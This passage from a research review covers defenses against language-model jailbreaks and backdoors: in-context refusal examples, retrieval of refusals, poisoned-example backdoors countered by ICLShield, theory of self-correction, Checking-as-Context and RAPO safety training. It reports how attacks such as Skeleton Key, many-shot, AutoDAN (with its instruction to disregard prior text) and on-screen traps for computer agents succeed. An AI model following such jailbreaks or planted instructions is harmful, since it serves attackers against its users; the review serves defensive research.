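| TAP | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

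SCR had the lowest rate in every row. ICD was clearly better than Self-reminder in 2023, but on these models the two were about equal against the first four attacks.

Skeleton Key still succeeded 20.4% of the time under SCR, and 32.6% of the time on Qwen. Poor retrieval probably doesn't explain this. Chen and colleagues found that for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the share of the four retrieved examples that came from the same attack approached 100% once the pool held 8 to 16 examples of it, even among 50,000 others. Qwen evidently received the right examples and often complied anyway. With three examples instead of four, the attack succeeded on Qwen 43.9% of the time, no lower than with no defense.

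SCR's prompt also contains a written instruction to answer safely, which the paper does not test without the examples. Self-reminder, which uses only a similar instruction, did much worse, so the examples probably account for most of the improvement.

Retrieval takes more time and memory than ICD. The MMLU test run took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9, because of the retrieval step and the longer prompts, and memory use almost doubled because the retrieval model needs 29 GB. Accuracy on MMLU did not change on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. On the programming test HumanEval, Llama lost 4.3 points while Qwen gained 11.6, a difference that reflects sensitivity to the prompt more than any real benefit. None of these tests contains many questions that resemble harmful ones. If a chemistry student asked about a toxic substance, the system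 could retrieve four refusals on the same subject, and the paper does not report how models respond in such cases.

SCR also depends on someone noticing a new jailbreak, collecting examples and checking the automatically written refusals. Until then, users are protected only by the general pool, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel attacks may get through. They contrast SCR with RapidResponse, which fine-tunes a model on a few examples of each new attack. RapidResponse has the same delay, and repeated fine-tuning is more expensive and can damage what the model has already learned. The paper doesn't measure the two methods against each other, or test an attacker who words a request so that the system retrieves the wrong examples.

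### Tests by other researchers

Anil and colleagues found that ICD barely weakened their many-shot attack on Claude 2.0, even though they used 20 example refusals, ten times as many as Wei and colleagues. The longest attack prompts still succeeded 54% of the time against ICD. A short warning that the question might be a trick, placed before the prompt and repeated in brief after it, lowered their success rate to 2%. More refusals might have helped, but Anil and colleagues consider a defense impractical if the developer has to lengthen it whenever the attack gets longer. They did not measure whether the warning made Claude less helpful.

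The warning differed from ICD in both wording and position, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* offers some evidence for position. Its defense, SafeEnd, places a refusal at the end, which substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks on both open models and models available only through an API, with little loss of usefulness. *PANDAS* (2025) confirms the weak result for refusals at the beginning, finding that ICD had limited effect against many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

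According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), examples of safe behaviour strengthen system messages that give the model a role but weaken those that give it a task. The paper advises developers who use task instructions to leave the examples out. This is a practical problem for ICD, which is meant to work with any system message.

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) extends the approach to AI agents that operate a computer. The danger to these agents often comes from the screen rather than the user, for instance when a pop-up or a hidden element on a web page diverts the agent from its work. The defense adds examples to the agent's history in which an agent identifies such a trap, ignores it and carries on. Refusing would be of little use, because the user's request is legitimate. The defense worked better when the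 agent looked for traps before planning its next action.

### Clean examples against poisoned ones

An attacker may also tamper with the examples that a developer supplies for an ordinary task. In this backdoor attack, a few poisoned examples teach the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears, while it handles other inputs normally. In *ICLShield*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose that the model learns both the real task and the backdoor from the same examples. They derive an upper bound on the backdoor's effect that depends on the ratio between the model's preference for the task and its preference for the backdoor. Their defense shifts this ratio by adding clean examples, chosen for their similarity and for the model's confidence in them.

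On average, ICLShield outperformed existing defenses by 26 percentage points. Against BadChain, a backdoor attack on step-by-step reasoning, it lowered the attack's success rate on GSM8K from 92.3% to 39.6%. On GPT-4o, it lowered the success rate of a backdoor attack on a news classification task from 11.8% to 2.3%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than one percentage point.

ICLShield's reasoning is close to the mixture theory behind ICD, since both treat examples as evidence that shifts the balance between two kinds of behaviour. But ICLShield does not appear to be derived from ICD. Ren and colleagues present their hypothesis as new, and their abstract does not mention ICD. In tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, they compare ICLShield with ONION and back-translation, which remove or reword suspicious text. The protective examples in ICLShield are also correct answers to the task at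 hand, whereas those in ICD are refusals.

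## How a model can use criticism of its own answer

ICD depends on known good answers, whereas self-correction uses the model's own attempts, each paired with a judgment called the critic. Even a bad attempt is useful, because its low score marks it as an answer to move away from.

Wang and colleagues proved that, on a simplified task, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can learn from such triples of query, answer and score without any change to its weights.

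### Learning from scored answers

The task is linear regression. The query x is a vector of length 1, and the correct answer is W\*x for some matrix W\* that the model never sees. The prompt contains several answers to the same query, some close to W\*x and some far from it, with scores that rank them. The model has to compare these answers, whereas in earlier theories of in-context learning it could fit the correct answers given in the prompt.

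Suppose there are two answers and y₁ has the higher score. Let W be the current guess at W\*, so that the model's prediction is Wx. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences, turns distances into a probability that y₁ is the better answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}+e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}$$

The loss is −log P, which is low when the prediction lies much closer to the better answer than to the worse one. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the prediction by

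$$\Delta W x = 2\eta\,\big(y_1 - (\beta_1 y_1 + \beta_2 y_2)\big)$$

where β₁ is the probability above and β₂ = 1 − β₁. The prediction moves away from the worse answer in the direction of the better one, and the steps get smaller as the model's ranking gets more confident.

A transformer can't update W while it reads a prompt, but every layer changes its internal representation of each item in the prompt. Proposition 3.1 of the paper connects these changes to an update of W. The loss depends only on the gaps between the prediction and the answers, so adding ΔWx to the prediction has the same effect on the loss as subtracting ΔWx from every answer.

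In an example with x = 1, W = 0 and η = 0.1, the better answer is 1 and the worse answer is −1. Both answers are equally far from the prediction of 0, so β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5 and the weighted average of the answers is 0. The step is 2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, which moves the prediction from 0 to 0.2 and raises the probability the model gives to the correct ranking from 50% to 69%. The transformer reaches the same loss by moving the answers to 0.8 and −1.2 and leaving W unchanged. Because the layer subtracts the step, an item whose answer started at 0 ends at −0.2, and reversing the sign gives the new prediction.

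With only two answers, further steps would push the prediction past 1 without limit, because a single comparison gives a direction but no distance. A longer ranking can stop this by constraining the prediction from several sides.

### Why the proof needs softmax, several heads and depth

An attention head computes a weighted average over the items in the prompt. The softmax function turns raw values into positive weights that add up to one, and it exaggerates differences between them. Wang and colleagues build the gradient step from two such heads:

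- One head multiplies the scores by a very large number before the softmax. Nearly all the weight then falls on the answer with the highest score, so the head returns y₁.
- The other head weights each answer by its closeness to the current prediction. The softmax of the negative squared distances is exactly β₁ and β₂, so the head returns the weighted average.

The layer multiplies the first output by −2η and the second by 2η, and adds both to every answer. The proof also needs earlier steps, such as a feed-forward step that approximates the squared distances.

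Ranking N answers is harder. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all N answers, then the best of the remaining N − 1, and so on. The last choice has only one option, so the gradient has N − 1 terms. A softmax head can find the top answer but not the fourth, so each block handles one term and then removes the winner. To do this, a third head subtracts the top score from all the scores. The softmax average falls just short of the true maximum, so only the winner stays slightly above zero. The feed-forward layer detects that positive remainder and pushes the winner's score and answer so far down that later blocks ignore it. A single gradient step therefore takes N − 1 blocks, or 19 blocks for 20 answers.

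The theorem shows only that weights with this effect exist, not that training produces them or that any language model corrects itself in this way. The main proof also lets each item use information from every other, whereas chat models process text from left to right. An appendix adapts the construction to that case by comparing each answer only with earlier ones.

### Tests on artificial data

Wang and colleagues then trained small GPT-2 networks with 20 layers and three attention heads on the regression task, giving them up to 20 scored answers per prompt. Each answer was a blend of the correct answer and a random one, and its score was the correct answer's share of the blend. The network's error fell as the prompt grew. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples did better than the network when there were few answers, but slightly worse when there were about 14.

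The comparison supports the theory less than it appears to. The gradient-descent baseline took 50 steps, which would require 650 blocks for 14 answers under the construction in the proof. The network had only 20 layers, so it evidently solved the task by some shorter method.

Changing the network gave results closer to the predictions:

- **Score noise:** Replacing more of the scores with random numbers made the error much larger, for the network and for gradient descent alike.
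- **Depth:** Five layers did much worse than 20, with little further gain after 15.
- **Heads:** One head struggled, while three, four and six did about equally well. Each head had a fixed size, so the one-head network was probably also much narrower.
- **Components:** Networks with linear attention in place of softmax, or without feed-forward layers, could hardly learn the task.

These tests show that the components in the proof matter for this kind of problem. They would matter for many other solutions too.

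### Checking-as-Context

In the practical method, Checking-as-Context (CaC), the model answers a request, is prompted to judge whether that answer was harmful or biased, and then answers again with the exchange in its context. The user sees only the last answer.

For jailbreaks, the researchers tested several versions on 100 AdvBench requests, normally with three rounds of checking. The basic version repeats the user's request before the final answer. Another keeps a stored conversation about other harmful requests, with answers and checks, and places it before the new request. The last asks the model to refine its answer in light of the check, without repeating the request. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna:

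| Version | GCG | Transferred GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Request repeated | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Stored checks | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Request to refine | 1% | 0% | 29% |

The main text of the paper reports only the last row, under the name CaC. The basic method had almost no effect against AutoDAN. Wang and colleagues explain that AutoDAN prompts contain an instruction to disregard what came before, so repeating the request also repeats that instruction. Most of the drop to 29% therefore depends on how the system asks for the final answer. The paper does not test the request to refine without a check before it, so how much the check contributes is unknown. On Llama 2, CaC lowered all three rates to 0%, as did ICD and Self-reminder.

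The timings leave some doubt about what the refining version did. One round of the basic method made Vicuna take 3.8 times as long, and three rounds 7.7 times. The refining version took only 1.05 and 1.31 times as long, about the same as stored checks. It probably used stored conversations too, which would make it more like ICD than the three-step description suggests.

The paper tested no attacks adapted to the checking step. On Vicuna, ICD lost most of its advantage against GCG once the attack was adapted to it, and CaC's 1% could be just as fragile. An attacker might, for example, optimise a prompt that makes the model both give a harmful answer and label it safe.

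Wang and colleagues report that the model's checks on jailbreaks were close to 100% accurate. But in the stored conversation they print, the model refuses each request and still agrees that its response was harmful. It seems to be judging the request instead of the answer. This mistake does no damage on AdvBench, where every request should be refused. It could cause problems with innocent questions that sound dangerous, and the jailbreak tables include no harmless requests.

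### Social bias

The other application used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". Other versions supply the missing fact, so a model can't score well by always choosing that answer. Self-correction raised accuracy in most categories for both Vicuna and Llama 2. The exception was physical appearance, where Llama 2 did slightly worse with self-correction.

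On Vicuna, the categories with the most accurate self-checks also gained the most, and the correlation was statistically significant. Since categories differ in many ways, a controlled test is better evidence. The researchers gave Vicuna a critic based on the correct answers, then replaced a growing share of its judgments with wrong ones. Accuracy fell almost linearly as that share grew. This supports the theory's central prediction that the quality of the critic limits the quality of the correction. However, a correct critic also reveals part of the solution, because a model that learns its choice was wrong has only two of the three options left.

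The 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model failed to improve even when the critic was always right, which fits the idea that a model needs depth to use criticism. Criticism in words worked better than a verdict alone, and step-by-step reasoning followed by a verdict worked best. Vicuna benefited from up to three rounds of criticism when the critic was always right, but its performance began to decline after about one round when it acted as its own critic.

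### Can models correct their own reasoning?

When the 2024 paper appeared, there was already strong evidence against self-correction in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve problems, review their solutions and try again without outside help. They then repeated the test, using the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

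| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers on GSM8K, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Labels showing the correct answers helped because they kept the model from changing right answers, but a user who already has those labels doesn't need the model.

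Wang and colleagues do not dispute these results. They reply that harm is easier to recognise than a flaw in an argument, particularly for models trained on human preferences, so a model can be good at criticising harmful answers but poor at criticising reasoning. Their theory treats a poor critic as a source of noisy supervision, which would be expected to lower accuracy. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about the tasks on which a model can judge its own answers.

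Huang and colleagues also made a criticism that is harder to answer. They found that some reported gains came from instructions that appeared only in the request for feedback. On a writing task, moving those instructions into the first prompt gave a score of 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%. The BBQ example in the 2024 paper has this weakness. Its checking prompt tells the model to be cautious if the question lacks specific context, which is most of what a model needs to know to answer the ambiguous questions. The paper compares CaC with the model's unaided first answer, not with a first answer given the same advice. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because Self-reminder puts a safety instruction in the first prompt and still let 94% of GCG attacks through on Vicuna.

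### Later evidence on how self-correction works

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models how accuracy changes over many rounds of unaided self-correction, and its predicted curves matched results from eight models on eight datasets. The theory puts an upper limit on the accuracy that unaided correction can reach. For example, if a model kept 90% of its right answers in each round and repaired 20% of its wrong ones, its accuracy would settle at about 67%, rising if it started at 50% and falling if it started at 80%. The in-context alignment theory has no equivalent limit.

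*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that 14 models without special reasoning training could correct errors in a user's text but often missed the same errors in their own, with a blind spot of 64.5%. In the 2024 theory, who wrote an answer makes no difference, because the same triple always produces the same update. The blind spot could still come from the critic if models judge their own text more leniently. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues for measuring separately how well models detect, locate and correct errors. It also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct, so a stronger model need not be better at self-correction.

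*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the proposed mechanism. The researchers asked six models to revise toxic text and measured how the models' internal representations changed. The change pointed in much the same direction as the difference between toxic and harmless text in general. In all six models, adding this change directly to the representations, without asking for a revision, reduced toxicity more than asking for one did.

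Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. On Qwen2.5 7B, average toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.19 in round one and only to 0.15 by round four. Requests to make harmless text toxic also worked, raising the same model's score from 0.02 to 0.78. This looks more like following an instruction than learning from a judgment, and the prompts contained no score or critique of the earlier answer. The experiment shows that models can improve without the comparison central to the 2024 theory, but it doesn't test the effect of adding a critic. The two explanations may overlap, since the gradient step in the proof also adds the same shift to every answer. Varying the scores and measuring whether the shift changes with them would help to distinguish the two.

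*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the levelling-off of performance over repeated rounds of self-correction to the model becoming less uncertain. It leaves the connection with in-context learning to future work.

The conclusion of Huang and colleagues also needs updating for reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible contradiction or failed check from corrections a model makes on doubt alone. Reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, consistently made corrections on doubt alone, while ordinary models rarely did. The study counted only solutions that ended correctly, so it shows that reasoning models can correct themselves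 this way, but not how often their doubts lead to wrong answers.

### From self-correction to safe reasoning

Zeming Wei has extended the theory to reasoning models with researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, without Yifei Wang or Yisen Wang. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the chain of thought as a context in which the model judges the request piece by piece. In their simplified setting, a jailbreak mixes one harmful concept with k harmless ones. They prove that the number of safety judgments the model needs to refuse grows at least in proportion to k, so more elaborate jailbreaks require longer safety reasoning.

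Their supporting measurements come from Qwen3 1.7B. The attack success rate rose from 9% to 58% between the simplest and the most complex of three levels of jailbreak, while the share of safety-related text in the model's refusals fell from 55% to 25%. At each level, refusals had a larger share of this text than harmful answers. But a model that is about to refuse will naturally write about safety, so the text may be as much a result of the decision to refuse as a cause of it. The theorem also concerns the amount of safety reasoning, not its share, and the average chain of thought tripled in length between these levels, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean less safety reasoning.

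RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) trains the model to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis suited to the complexity of the request. Unlike ICD and CaC, it changes the model's weights. It first fine-tunes the model on examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for an analysis of suitable depth and, separately, for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, a collection of varied jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 7.4% on Qwen3 8B and from 68.7% to 5.6% on a small DeepSeek model.

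It is less clear how much of this is due to the theory. On Qwen3 1.7B, the rate was 36.1% after fine-tuning alone. Adding only the reward for the final response lowered it to 22.3%, adding only the reward for the analysis lowered it to 34.4%, and adding both lowered it to 15.8%. The reward for the analysis, which the theory suggested, helped mainly when combined with the ordinary reward for the final response.

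With RAPO, the PAIR and TAP attacks succeeded 17% and 19% of the time on Qwen3 1.7B, and 15% and 14% of the time on the DeepSeek model. One competing method did better than RAPO against PAIR on Qwen, limiting its success rate to 14%. The attacks used Qwen3 1.7B without RAPO to write their prompts, so a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

After the training, Qwen3 8B answered 90.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 99.2%, and its score on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro fell from 63.0% to 60.3%. Other methods can reduce performance far more. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested R2D, which also trains explicit safety reasoning, and found that Qwen3 8B's average on a different set of reasoning tests dropped from 81.3% to 61.4%.

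*Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off in prompting and fine-tuning. Research outside the group has also found tension between reasoning and safety. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored safety but weakened its reasoning. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that strengthening certain patterns of reasoning, through training or the prompt, can cause misalignment. A model that reasons better may therefore be a better critic of its own answers but still need separate training to use that ability for safety.
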